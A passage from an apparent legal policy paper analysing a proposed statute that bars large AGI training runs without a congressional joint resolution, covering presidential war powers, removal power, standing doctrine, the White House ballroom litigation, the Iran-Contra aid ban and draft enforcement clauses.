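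Bush did contest other parts of the defence legislation he signed in late 2003. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004*, Bush (2003) wrote that one section would "purport to place limits" on how many days a member of the armed forces could be deployed. "Purport" is the usual word in these statements for a rule the President does not fully accept. Bush also claimed a right to leave information out of the reports the act required if it could harm national security. Three weeks later, in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004*, Bush (2003) used "purports" again for a provision requiring him to request money for major intelligence systems.

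A President who signed the AGI bill would probably make similar reservations about the contents of the classified annex. These reservations would matter less than under an ordinary reporting law, because members can refuse to approve a run if the annex is incomplete.

### The testing ban in 2025 and 2026

On October 29, 2025, Trump said he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that a contained underground explosion would take at least 36 months to prepare. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said he did not expect explosive tests, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

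The 1992 ban would not have stopped Trump if he had meant explosive tests, because it ends once a foreign state tests after September 30, 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the halt has continued because successive Presidents chose to observe it. Congress moved the ban to another part of the U.S. Code in December 2025, and the new text, *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), keeps the exception. The long halt is therefore weaker evidence of obedience to the ban than it appears, since the prohibition ended with India's tests in May 1998.

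Two proposals would restore a statutory limit on nuclear testing. The *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (Cortez Masto and Rosen, 2025) would require 180 days' notice and a joint resolution before any explosive test. A foreign test would allow the President to ask for approval but would no longer lift the ban. The bill also requires approval by two-thirds of all senators, though a later Senate could probably drop that requirement by changing its rules. The shorter *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Vasquez, 2026), from June 2026, would have barred any underground test not "specifically authorized by law".

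The AGI bill should not repeat the mistake of 1992 by letting a foreign state's action end the ban. Members worried about China might want clause (a) to lapse if a foreign state trained a model above the threshold. A foreign state could do that within weeks of enactment, if none had already, and the ban would end permanently. A foreign training run is instead a reason for Congress to vote quickly.

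In its plans for the nuclear stockpile, the government makes the broader claim that the President could declare a national emergency and waive all "applicable statutory and regulatory restrictions" on a nuclear test, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But an emergency declaration only lets the President use powers granted by other statutes. Unless one of them allows the waiver, the claim again depends on inherent authority.

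### Building a system and using it

The President's case is stronger once a model exists and American forces are fighting. Barron and Lederman distinguish the power to decide who commands the forces from the power to decide what the forces may do. Congress cannot appoint another commander in chief or protect a general from the President's orders. It has much wider power over what the forces may do, and has used that power during wars.

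In the summer of 1973, American aircraft were bombing Cambodia. Congress voted to cut off the money immediately, but President Nixon vetoed the bill. Congress and Nixon then agreed to end the funding on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day. The cut-off thus restricted the President's use of pilots, aircraft and bombs he already had. However, it ended a whole campaign and did not direct how pilots flew individual missions.

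Suppose the United States is at war over Taiwan, and the President orders a new training run that Congress has refused. The run will take 90 days in a Tennessee laboratory. Congress still has its full powers over money, property and supply, and the order has little in common with moving a fleet. The war makes the need more urgent but doesn't change who has the power to meet it, just as the Korean War did not give Truman the power to seize the steel mills.

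Suppose Congress has approved a model for missile defence, and the annex limits how much computing it may use. China fires more missiles than expected, and the model could stop more of them by exceeding the limit. A commander would exceed it, and few judges would object. Enforcing clause (d) here would come close to directing a battle, which Chase thought Congress could not do. Congress could avoid most such conflicts by approving broad categories of military use and keeping tight computing limits for other work, such as AI research.

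The case is harder when a model is finished but still waiting for its deployment vote. The President would call it an existing weapon and its use a tactical choice. Congress could reply that it never supplied this weapon for use, because clause (b)(2) approves a run for testing only. Congress has the better argument if the plan is to put the model in charge of targeting for the rest of a war, but the President does if troops are under fire and the model could save them that day. Clause (f)(5) forbids using the model even for emergency attacks abroad, so it is probably the part of the bill most open to a constitutional challenge in wartime.

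Some lawyers also believe that a President may break any law to save the country. Dehn (2012) describes an alleged power to do whatever is necessary against an imminent threat to the nation's existence, and notes that courts have never clearly addressed it. Barron and Lederman, who reject most preclusive claims, accept that a President would have some basis for disregarding a statute if the nation's survival required it. They also find some precedent for a President acting against a statute in an emergency while Congress is out of session.

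Neither idea does much to justify training a model without Congress, because training takes long enough for Congress to return. Necessity might justify using a finished model against an attack already under way, although clause (f) would usually permit that anyway.

The fallback claim is that the approval requirement is void "at least in wartime". This would lift the requirement much of the time, since the 2001 authorisation of force is still in effect and the war with Iran lasted for most of 2026. The courts have not accepted a general wartime exemption. *Little v. Barreme* and *Youngstown* both arose during fighting, and in *Hamdan*, decided while the war in Afghanistan continued, the Court ruled that military trials at Guantánamo broke a statute.

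### Control over officials after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The statute let a President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that this restriction violated the Constitution. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to shield the heads of such commissions from removal without cause.

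*Trump v. Slaughter* did not give the President power to do what the law forbids, though its reasoning may sound like support for inherent authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that Article II puts all executive power in one person, so an officer who exercises that power must answer to the President. The case was about who controls officials when they carry out the law. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress can still withdraw powers from an agency, abolish it, or make it follow set procedures.

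*Slaughter* is a bigger problem for the main alternative to a congressional vote, which is to have an independent commission approve each training run. The President could now probably dismiss commissioners who refused approval and appoint others. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it relied on that institution's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack. A joint resolution avoids the problem because the President cannot dismiss members of Congress.

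Clause (f) of the illustrative bill requires the head of an agency to sign an emergency certificate along with the President. In a military emergency, the President could object that this gives a subordinate a veto over the commander in chief, but the President can replace the subordinate within the hour. The independent evaluator in clause (d) is legally safer, because the evaluator only advises members, and the Supreme Court has accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work.

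The Court did not decide whether the President may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints. The ruling also casts some doubt on the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Both points matter to a laboratory manager who receives an unlawful order. If the President can dismiss anyone who refuses, a manager who agrees may eventually take over, though the run would still be illegal.

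### Emergency laws and secret opinions

A President might avoid the constitutional argument by claiming that some existing statute already permits the run. The Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, makes that claim harder to defend. The President had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets him "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorise tariffs. The government had conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime.

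The ruling does not settle what a Commander in Chief may build, because it interprets one statute and concerns tariffs, a form of tax, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. But it shows that a majority of the Court will rule against a President's central economic policy even when the President invokes an emergency and foreign affairs. The Court would respond similarly to a claim that the Defense Production Act's general words about national defence override clause (a), and clause (b)(4) would also count against that claim.

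The claim has worked better inside the executive branch. The surveillance programme that worried Senator Rockefeller in 2003 intercepted some Americans' international communications without the warrants required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. That Act described its procedures as the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and it expressly addressed war, allowing surveillance without warrants for 15 days after a declaration. The Justice Department argued that the 2001 authorisation of force had implicitly made an exception, and that otherwise the Act might be unconstitutional. The programme continued for years under secret legal opinions, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

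An AGI project could begin in the same way, with an opinion that only a few officials had read. Existing law requires the Attorney General to tell Congress when the Justice Department decides not to enforce a statute because it considers the statute unconstitutional, but allows 30 days for the report. A third of a 90-day run could be over by then. The illustrative bill therefore adds two paragraphs to clause (f):

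> (7) This clause contains the only exceptions to clause (a), in war and in peace. If a court holds any limit in this clause invalid, the permission in paragraph (1) ends.
>
> (8) Nobody may begin a covered run or covered deployment in reliance on a legal opinion that this Act does not bind the President until seven days after every member of Congress has been able to read the whole opinion.

Paragraph (7) prevents lawyers from reading an implied wartime exception into the statute. Its second sentence addresses the problem in *Chadha*, where the Court struck down the legislative veto but left the executive's power in place. If a court struck out the ban on police uses, for example, the President would also lose the emergency permission and would need a congressional vote.

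A President who believes the whole Act is void will believe paragraph (8) is void too. But engineers and contracting officers would know that Congress was supposed to have seen the opinion, and they could ask for proof before starting the run.

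## Who could bring a violation to court

If the engineers start the run anyway, somebody has to ask a court to stop it. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury that a court order would remedy. In 2026 this rule decided a dispute over a statute very similar to clause (a). That statute has barred new buildings on federal parkland in Washington "without express authority of Congress" since 1912, and President Trump was building a ballroom at the White House without having asked for that authority.

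### The White House ballroom

In July 2025 the White House announced a 90,000-square-foot ballroom, to be paid for with private donations. In October, crews took three days to demolish the East Wing and clear the site. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, sued on December 12.

The government told the trial judge, Richard Leon, that the design was not final and that the underground work would not determine the ballroom's size. Relying on this, Leon declined to issue an emergency order. In February 2026 he refused a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant while a case continues. The Trust had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge the acts of federal agencies. The government replied that the office managing the project, which runs the President's household, was not an agency. The Trust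 rewrote its complaint, and on March 31 Leon ordered construction to stop. In April he narrowed the order to cover only above-ground construction, with exceptions for security.

On August 7 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order two to one. Judges Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, concluded that the government very likely had no authority to build. The main statute it relied on allows Congress to fund the "alteration" and "improvement" of the President's residence, and Congress had provided only $2.475 million, for maintenance and safety. The judges had asked the government's lawyer when it became too late for a court to stop the project. The lawyer answered that "it would have been improper to enjoin it even on day one".

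Construction never paused, because judges suspended every injunction before it took effect. On August 21 Chief Justice Roberts suspended the last one while the Supreme Court considered the government's request for a longer delay. By then the administration was saying that the project was 65 percent complete, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court clears way for White House ballroom construction to continue* (2026).

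Ten days later, in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the work go on, because the Trust probably lacked standing. The Trust had relied on an injury to one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who expected to visit the area about once a month. Hoagland said that so large a ballroom would harm her aesthetic, cultural and historical interests in the White House. In an unsigned opinion, the majority classed this as "offense, disagreement, or distaste", which does not count as a concrete injury. The majority said the case differed from an earlier one in which pollution had stopped people from fishing and swimming in a river, and it gave no weight to Hoagland's expertise. It reasoned that if distaste were enough, nearly every citizen could challenge nearly every government action.

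The majority also thought a halt would probably harm national security. It cited sworn statements from the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Secret Service, among others. The Secretary of the Army had written that the ballroom's height and mass would shield a military installation underneath it.

The majority did not decide whether the ballroom was legal. Roberts, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, thought it "likely unlawful". He noted that under the Court's precedents a wish to look at a crocodile can support a lawsuit, and saw no reason to treat a wish to look at the White House differently. The legal journalist Molly Roberts (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Ballroom Non-Decision*, called the majority's reasoning circular because the majority never explained what separates an aesthetic injury from mere offence. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases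 Was Always Too Strict* (2026) also sided with the dissent. The criticism is persuasive, but the order remains in force while the government seeks full review. According to Law360's *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*, the government has since asked the justices to end the litigation.

A public-interest group would have an even weaker case against an AGI project. Hoagland could at least see the ballroom on her walks, but training a model does not change what anyone sees. Millions of people fear what AGI might do, and courts treat such a widely shared complaint as a matter for elections.

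### Members of Congress

Individual members can rarely sue over an injury to Congress. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the President cancel single items in spending bills. Although the law expressly gave members a right to sue, the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the loss of power fell on all members alike and did not affect any of them personally. The Court also gave some weight to both houses' opposition to the suit. A year later, it struck down the same law in a challenge brought by New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers, who stood to lose money.

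*Coleman v. Miller* (1939) is the main exception. The Kansas senate split 20 to 20 on a constitutional amendment about child labour, which should have defeated it, but the lieutenant governor cast the deciding vote for it. The Court let the 20 opponents sue because, if they were right about the law, the lieutenant governor had completely nullified their votes.

*Coleman* might help members sue if the House rejected a training run by 220 to 210 and the laboratory began it anyway. The 220 could argue that they had won a specific vote and that the President had disregarded the result. If the President never submitted the run to Congress, they would have no vote to cite. Even after a vote, the D.C. Circuit might dismiss their suit. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), it dismissed a suit by members who opposed the bombing of Yugoslavia, reasoning that Congress could have passed a law to forbid it.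 Clause (a) would already be such a law, but the government could answer that Congress still had other tools, such as impeachment or cutting the laboratory's budget.

Members of Congress have a better claim when a statute grants something to each of them personally. Since 2020, spending laws have forbidden the Department of Homeland Security to use its money to keep members out of immigration detention centres. The department began to require seven days' notice of visits anyway. Several members sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and won a first ruling in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025).

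In May 2026 the appeals court refused, by 3–0, to suspend an order against the notice rule, but Dinan (2026) reported in the Washington Times that it issued no majority opinion. Judge Neomi Rao wrote in a statement (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that the right to inspect detention centres belonged to Congress and that no statute could turn it into a personal right of its members. She voted against the government only because it had not shown that the visits would seriously harm it while the case continued. The ruling is therefore weak support for members' standing.

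Clause (d) of the illustrative bill gives every member of Congress a right to read the classified annex, so if an agency refused a member access, that member could bring a similar case. A member who won would get to read the annex, but the training run would continue.

### One house of Congress

A whole legislature is in a stronger position to sue than its individual members. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court let the legislature sue over a ballot measure that had taken away its power to draw election districts. Both chambers had voted to bring the case, and the injury was to the institution itself. The Court said it was not deciding whether Congress could sue the President.

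Four years later, in *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill*, the Court refused to let one chamber defend a districting plan on its own. Virginia's constitution gave the power to draw districts to the two chambers together, so one of them could not assert it alone. If the House or the Senate sued alone, the government would cite this case first, since approving a run also takes both chambers.

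The D.C. Circuit has been more willing to grant the House standing. In *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020), seven of nine judges held that a House committee could sue to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer. The committee had a right to evidence, and McGahn had refused to give it. The committee had issued the subpoena in April 2019, but McGahn did not testify until June 2021, under a settlement with the next administration.

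*House of Representatives v. Mnuchin* (2020) is the closest case to an AGI dispute. Congress had given President Trump much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he took billions of dollars from other programmes. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, which both houses must approve. The D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue over the spending, comparing the requirement to a treasury with two keys and reasoning that the President had taken the House's key. But the House could not sue merely because officials had broken the Administrative Procedure Act. President Biden then stopped work on the wall, and in October 2021 the Supreme Court vacated the ruling because the dispute had ended. Other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

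Some of Trump's opponents want the House to bring such a suit over his ballroom, now that Democrats have won both chambers. Taylor (2026), in *Investigations won’t be enough. The next Congress should sue Trump himself*, notes that either chamber can authorise a suit by a simple majority. Raw Story's *Boehner loophole could blow up Trump’s billion-dollar ballroom* (2026) suggests using a Republican House's 2014 suit against the Obama administration as a model. Molly Roberts expects any ruling for Congress to come after the ballroom is finished.

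### Why a bypassed vote is a better claim

The 2014 suit shows which complaints a house can bring. The House objected that the Obama administration, in carrying out its health insurance law, had postponed a rule requiring large employers to offer insurance and had paid insurers billions of dollars that, it said, Congress had never appropriated. A district judge, Rosemary Collyer, dismissed the first complaint and heard the second. The first complaint concerned how officials carried out a law, and Congress has no more right than anyone else to have a court supervise that. Spending without an appropriation took away the House's own power to refuse the money.

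An unapproved training run resembles the second complaint. Clause (a) requires each house's consent for the run, so a President who starts one without asking deprives both houses of a decision that belongs to them. If officials had approval but then broke a safety rule in the annex, the violation would be closer to the first complaint.

The counter-argument is that this distinction would cover every ban, because Congress can lift any ban by passing a new law. A factory that the government builds in breach of the Clean Air Act also lacks the consent of both houses, because neither has voted to exempt it. If every such breach counted as bypassing Congress, either house could sue over any illegal act by the executive, which Collyer and the *Mnuchin* judges refused to allow. On this view, adding the words "unless a joint resolution approves it" to a ban changes very little, and *Raines* holds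 that Congress cannot create standing by statute for a plaintiff who has no injury.

The house's best answer to this serious objection is the second sentence of clause (a), which forbids officials to spend federal funds on an unapproved run. Breaching that ban would arguably mean spending without an appropriation, which violates the Constitution as well as the statute and fits the reasoning in *Mnuchin*. The government would respond by citing *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The house also could not use this answer if a company trained the model at its own expense in return for later contracts.

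A chamber of Congress with a good claim may still choose not to sue. If the President's party controls both chambers, neither is likely to vote to sue over the President's project.

### The Comptroller General

In one statute, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, Congress gave one of its own officials the power to sue. The Act limits the President's ability to withhold money that Congress has told the executive to spend. If the President withholds it unlawfully, the Comptroller General may sue for its release after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days while it is in session. The only such suit, in 1975, concerned housing money and ended when the government released the funds.

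Courts have since relied on the Impoundment Control Act in ruling against other plaintiffs. In 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and organisations that were due to receive some of it sued. On August 13 a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one, holding that only the Comptroller General could enforce the Act. A revised opinion on August 28 left room for the organisations to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the spending laws themselves. On September 26 the Supreme Court, in an emergency order, let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen because it thought the Impoundment Control Act probably ruled out those suits too.

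If the AGI statute named only one official who could sue, courts might likewise conclude that Congress meant to exclude everyone else. *Bowsher v. Synar* also makes it doubtful that the Comptroller General could enforce the law, so the illustrative bill gives that office no power to sue.

### Staff, contractors, competitors and states

An engineer fired by the laboratory for refusing to work on an illegal run has clearly suffered an injury. But federal employees must usually take such complaints to a special board first, and the remedy is normally getting the job back. An engineer who objects but keeps the job would have a harder time showing an injury. In *Crane v. Johnson* (2015), immigration officers argued that a new policy forced them to break the law and their oaths of office. A federal appeals court dismissed their case, partly because nobody had been punished for disobeying the policy.

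A contractor has a strong claim if the government forces it to take part. The steel companies in *Youngstown* had lost control of their mills, and nobody doubted that they could sue. A company ordered under the Defense Production Act to train a model would be in a similar position. Most contractors would want the work, however, and a company earning billions from a training run has no reason to challenge it.

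Competitors can sue when the government's action costs them business. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed companies that sold data processing to challenge a ruling that let banks sell it too. An AI company could make the same argument if the government offered its own model to the public. During training, the injury would more likely be a delay in getting chips. If a company's order arrived six months late because a supplier had to serve the laboratory first, the company would have a loss that a court can measure.

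States have often sued the federal government, with mixed results. Missouri defeated President Biden's plan to cancel student debt because a state-created loan company would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court warned that almost any federal policy affects state budgets indirectly, and that such effects are weak grounds for a suit. If a data center strained the grid, a state could point to higher electricity prices for its own offices, but it would need figures to show that the training run had caused the increase.

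The neighbours of the data center may have a better claim to standing than any of these. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two planned nuclear plants challenged a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The Court accepted that they had standing because the plants would warm the lakes they used, even though their legal challenge was unrelated to that harm. The ballroom ruling does not affect standing based on such injuries. A family that breathes exhaust from the gas turbines powering a training run might therefore be able to sue over the run, even though a scientist who believes the model could kill everyone might not.

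Deployment will often injure people more directly than training, for example when police use a model to choose whom to arrest. But the people arrested may never learn that police used a model to choose them.

### Barriers after standing

A plaintiff with standing also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring that kind of claim. The House committee in the McGahn case won on standing on August 7, 2020, but lost three weeks later when a smaller panel held that no statute allowed it to sue. The full court set the panel's ruling aside, and the case settled without resolving the question.

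In the ballroom case, this barrier delayed the Trust by months because its first claims did not apply to the office in charge. After the Trust changed them, the government argued that the Park Service had authority to build, though the government had earlier said the Park Service was not directing the project.

The Trust's new claim was that officials had acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely beyond their legal powers. Courts sometimes hear such claims when no statute provides for a suit, but the Supreme Court has compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football. Millett and Garcia thought the 1912 ban was clear enough for the claim to succeed. Rao, dissenting, replied that the ban only requires the court to check what other statutes authorise, and that an arguable reading of those statutes is enough to defeat such a claim.

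Courts leave some disputes, called political questions, to the elected branches. Judges have used this doctrine to avoid deciding when a war has begun. The doctrine should matter less here. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the passport case *Zivotofsky*, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether an official must obey a statute even when the subject is foreign policy. A judge can easily find out whether Congress has approved a run. It would be harder to judge whether a model could "probably prevent much of the harm" in an emergency under clause (f), and a court would probably accept the President's view unless it was plainly invented.

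Secrecy is a greater obstacle. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the flight had tested secret equipment. The Supreme Court held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets, and it upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

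The state secrets privilege can also end a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy disputed who was to blame for the failure of a stealth aircraft. The companies' defence depended on secrets, so the Court declined to decide it and left both sides where they stood. In a suit over an AGI run, the plaintiff might need to prove how many operations the laboratory had used, and the government would probably claim that the number was secret.

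The last barrier is the time courts take to rule. Judge Leon issued his first injunction 109 days after the Trust sued, the appeals court ruled after 238 days, and the Supreme Court ruled after 262. A 90-day training run that began on the day of the suit would have ended 19 days before the first injunction. Courts can move faster, as the Supreme Court did when it decided *Youngstown* 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills.

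### The litigation clause

The first part of clause (g) deals with lawsuits:

> (g) ENFORCEMENT. (1) Either house may, by majority vote, sue in its own name to stop a run or deployment that violates clause (a).
>
> (2) Any person or State injured by such a run or deployment may also sue. The rights in this clause do not exclude each other or any other remedy.
>
> (3) A suit may name any officer, agency, contractor or other person whom clause (a) covers, except the President, whether or not another law treats the defendant as an agency.
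>
> (4) Three judges of the federal district court in Washington must hear the suit. They must decide within seven days whether to order a pause, and within 30 days whether the run or deployment is lawful. Either side may appeal directly to the Supreme Court.
>
> (5) If the plaintiff shows good reason to believe that a covered run or deployment has begun, the defendants must identify the joint resolution that approved it or prove that it needed none. If they do neither, the judges must order the run or deployment to stop, and may not weigh the benefits of letting it continue.
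>
> (6) The judges may inspect any classified evidence in private, including computing records, and must let cleared lawyers for each side see what they need. The state secrets privilege does not permit the defendants to withhold evidence from the judges or to have the suit dismissed. If the defendants withhold evidence, the judges must presume that it would have shown a violation.
>
> (7) A suit does not end because a run has finished. If the run was unlawful, the judges must order officials to seal every copy of the model until an Act of Congress decides what happens to it.

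A statute can fully remedy the lack of a cause of action, and paragraphs (1) and (2) do so. The second sentence of paragraph (2) responds to the foreign aid rulings. The paragraph's first sentence also helps the neighbour with the turbine fumes. Courts normally require a plaintiff's interests to be among those that a statute protects, but in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court dropped this requirement where Congress had allowed "any person" to sue.

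Paragraph (3) ensures that a defendant remains even if the government moves a project from one office to another. It leaves out the President because courts have avoided giving Presidents direct orders since the 1860s. They order subordinates instead, as in *Youngstown* and the ballroom case. An order to the laboratory's director would be enough to stop a run.

Three-judge courts save time because their rulings skip the appeals court, where the ballroom case spent almost four months. One such court took 57 days to rule on the budget law in *Bowsher v. Synar*. But another took 13 months to rule on the 2002 campaign finance law, even though Congress had told it to hurry. Paragraph (4) therefore sets deadlines. Judges would usually meet them, although Congress could do little if they did not.

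Judges have to decide whether to stop the run, because *Chadha* probably rules out stopping it automatically as soon as a house sues. Congress might prefer an automatic stop, which would be quicker.

Paragraph (5) makes the government prove that its project was authorised. Rao thought that the Trust had to show that no law authorised the ballroom, but proving a negative is difficult when the government holds the documents. The burden on a lawful project is light, because its lawyers could answer most suits quickly by citing the joint resolution's number. This also limits the damage from competitors or activists who sue only to cause delay.

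The ban on weighing benefits responds to the security statements in the ballroom case. Judges normally compare the harm to each side before they issue an injunction, and an administration can always describe a halt as dangerous. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court let the Navy keep bombing a range off Puerto Rico while it applied for a pollution permit it should already have had, because the statute did not clearly require an immediate stop. In the Tellico Dam case, the Court read the statute as leaving judges no choice but to order a stop, and it stopped the dam. An explicit ban on weighing benefits should produce the same result as in Tellico. The justices could still suspend the order while they considered an appeal, and two months might be long enough to finish the training run.

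Congress's power to override the state secrets privilege is less certain. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Court held that a surveillance law with its own procedure for secret evidence had not displaced the privilege, partly because the law never mentioned it. Paragraph (6) does mention it, but the Court left open whether the privilege is an ordinary rule of evidence, which Congress can change, or rests partly on the President's constitutional powers. The presumption against the defendants is the safer part of paragraph (6), because it lets the government keep its secret if it accepts losing the case. Congress already accepts a similar trade-off in criminal trials, where a judge may dismiss charges if prosecutors will not release classified evidence that the defence needs.

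Because the court can still order the model sealed after a run has ended, the case does not become moot. The order also gives officials less reason to rush a run to completion. But as with deletion, no judge could be sure that officials had handed over every copy.

Paragraph (1) shows that Congress wants each house to be able to sue, and a house that votes to sue avoids one of the weaknesses of the plaintiffs' case in *Raines*. The Supreme Court could still hold that neither house has the injury the Constitution requires for standing against the executive, and a statute cannot supply that injury.

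A house of Congress should therefore look for a second plaintiff with an ordinary injury. Representative Mike Synar challenged the budget law in 1985 under a clause that let members of Congress sue. A union of federal employees, whose members were about to lose a pension increase, joined the suit. Because one plaintiff with standing was enough, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Synar had standing. For an AGI run, the second plaintiff could be a chip buyer or a neighbour of the data center, but only if someone outside the project knew about the run.

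## Enforcement outside the courts, and ways around the law

Congress once required its approval for covert military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and officials evaded the requirement for two years before the public found out.

### The Contra aid law

The ban was section 8066 of the defence spending law for 1985, whose text Congress settled in October 1984 (U.S. Congress, 1984). It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua, "directly or indirectly". The ban would end if, after February 28, 1985, the President sent Congress a report justifying the aid and a joint resolution approving the aid became law. The section capped the aid at $14 million and set out an expedited procedure like the one in the MX law.

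On April 23, 1985, the Senate approved the aid by 53 to 46, according to Los Angeles Times' *Split Vote on Aid a Stinging Defeat for the President*. The House rejected it the same day by 248 to 180, and Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves but House Rejects Funds for Contras* (1985) counted 40 Republicans among the opponents. The next day the House also rejected a Republican plan for non-military aid, by 215 to 213 (Los Angeles Times' *CONTRAS*). The ban stayed in force because one house had rejected the aid.

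The administration already had other money. President Reagan's national security adviser had persuaded Saudi Arabia by May 1984 to give the Contras $1 million a month, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel, the outside prosecutor who later investigated the affair. The U.S. Congress (1987) reported in *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* that the President and his staff raised $34 million from foreign countries by early 1986 and that private donors gave another $2.7 million. Together, these sums were more than two and a half times what the House had refused.

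Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, ran the operation through a private organisation called the Enterprise. It had its own aeroplanes, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts, and took some of the profit from secret sales of American missiles to Iran. Officials assured Congress that they were obeying the law. The operation became public because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane on October 5, 1986, and captured an American crewman, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*.

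The ban did stop the CIA's official programme. A White House memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* (1987) quotes CIA headquarters' order to its field stations to "cease and desist" from any support. Some CIA officers later helped North anyway, but the agency as a whole could no longer pay for the war.

The memorandum also describes two gaps in the ban. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the ban covered the National Security Council's staff, but a White House oversight board advised in September 1985 that it did not. The law also restricted "funds", and the administration's lawyers stressed that it did not restrict conduct. Clause (a) of the illustrative bill closes both gaps by naming every officer and agency and banning the run itself.

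A large training run would be harder to fund in secret than a guerrilla army because the data center alone may cost billions of dollars, though an AI company could afford that.

### Spending bans and criminal penalties

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available for a purpose. If no money is available for a training run, spending any money on it breaks the Act. Officials who break the Act can lose their jobs, and those who break it knowingly can go to prison for up to two years. The official who certifies an illegal payment may also have to repay it personally. Officials far below the President therefore have a reason to ask whether a run has been approved.

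In practice the Antideficiency Act works as a warning, because prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction under it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had violated the Act by spending nearly $1 million on that year's Taliban prisoner exchange without the required notice to Congress, but nobody was charged. The Justice Department has also argued for a narrower reading, under which breaking a spending ban might not violate the Act unless the ban appears in a spending law.

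Secret accounts are another weakness, because the CIA director can account for confidential spending with a signed certificate instead of receipts. When Congress resumed military aid to the Contras in 1986, opponents won a clause that barred Reagan from supplementing it with such funds (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Bars Use of CIA’s Secret Funds to Supplement Aid*). The AGI bill also has to cover secret funds.

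The Contra law had no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on charges such as lying to Congress and destroying documents. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* lists 14 people charged and 11 convicted. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. Both men had testified to Congress under a promise of immunity, and the judges thought their testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trials. On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's Vice President, pardoned six people, two of them before trial. Only Thomas Clines, who was convicted of tax offences, served a prison sentence.

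The most important charge, that North, Poindexter and two businessmen had conspired to support a war in defiance of Congress, never reached a jury. A judge ruled that this would be a crime, but prosecutors had to drop the charge when the administration refused to declassify documents that North needed for his defence. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations* objected that the Attorney General can end a case this way without court review, even when the defendants are officials of the same administration.

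Prosecutors would rely on fewer secrets to prove a narrower crime. To convict someone of starting an unapproved training run, they would have to prove the run's size, who ordered it, and that no joint resolution had approved it. The size might still be secret, but the rest would be easier to prove in open court than a worldwide conspiracy.

No statute can limit the pardon power. A pardon cannot cover a crime that nobody has committed yet, but a President can promise one beforehand and sign it on the last day in office. *Trump v. United States* would probably protect the President from prosecution for ordering a violation, although it did not extend that immunity to subordinates. The usual five-year limit on federal charges could also run out while the same President was still in office.

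> (8) No money is available, under the Antideficiency Act or otherwise, for a run or deployment that clause (a) forbids. No officer or employee may request, accept or direct money, computers or services for it from any source, including a donor, a foreign government or a confidential fund.
>
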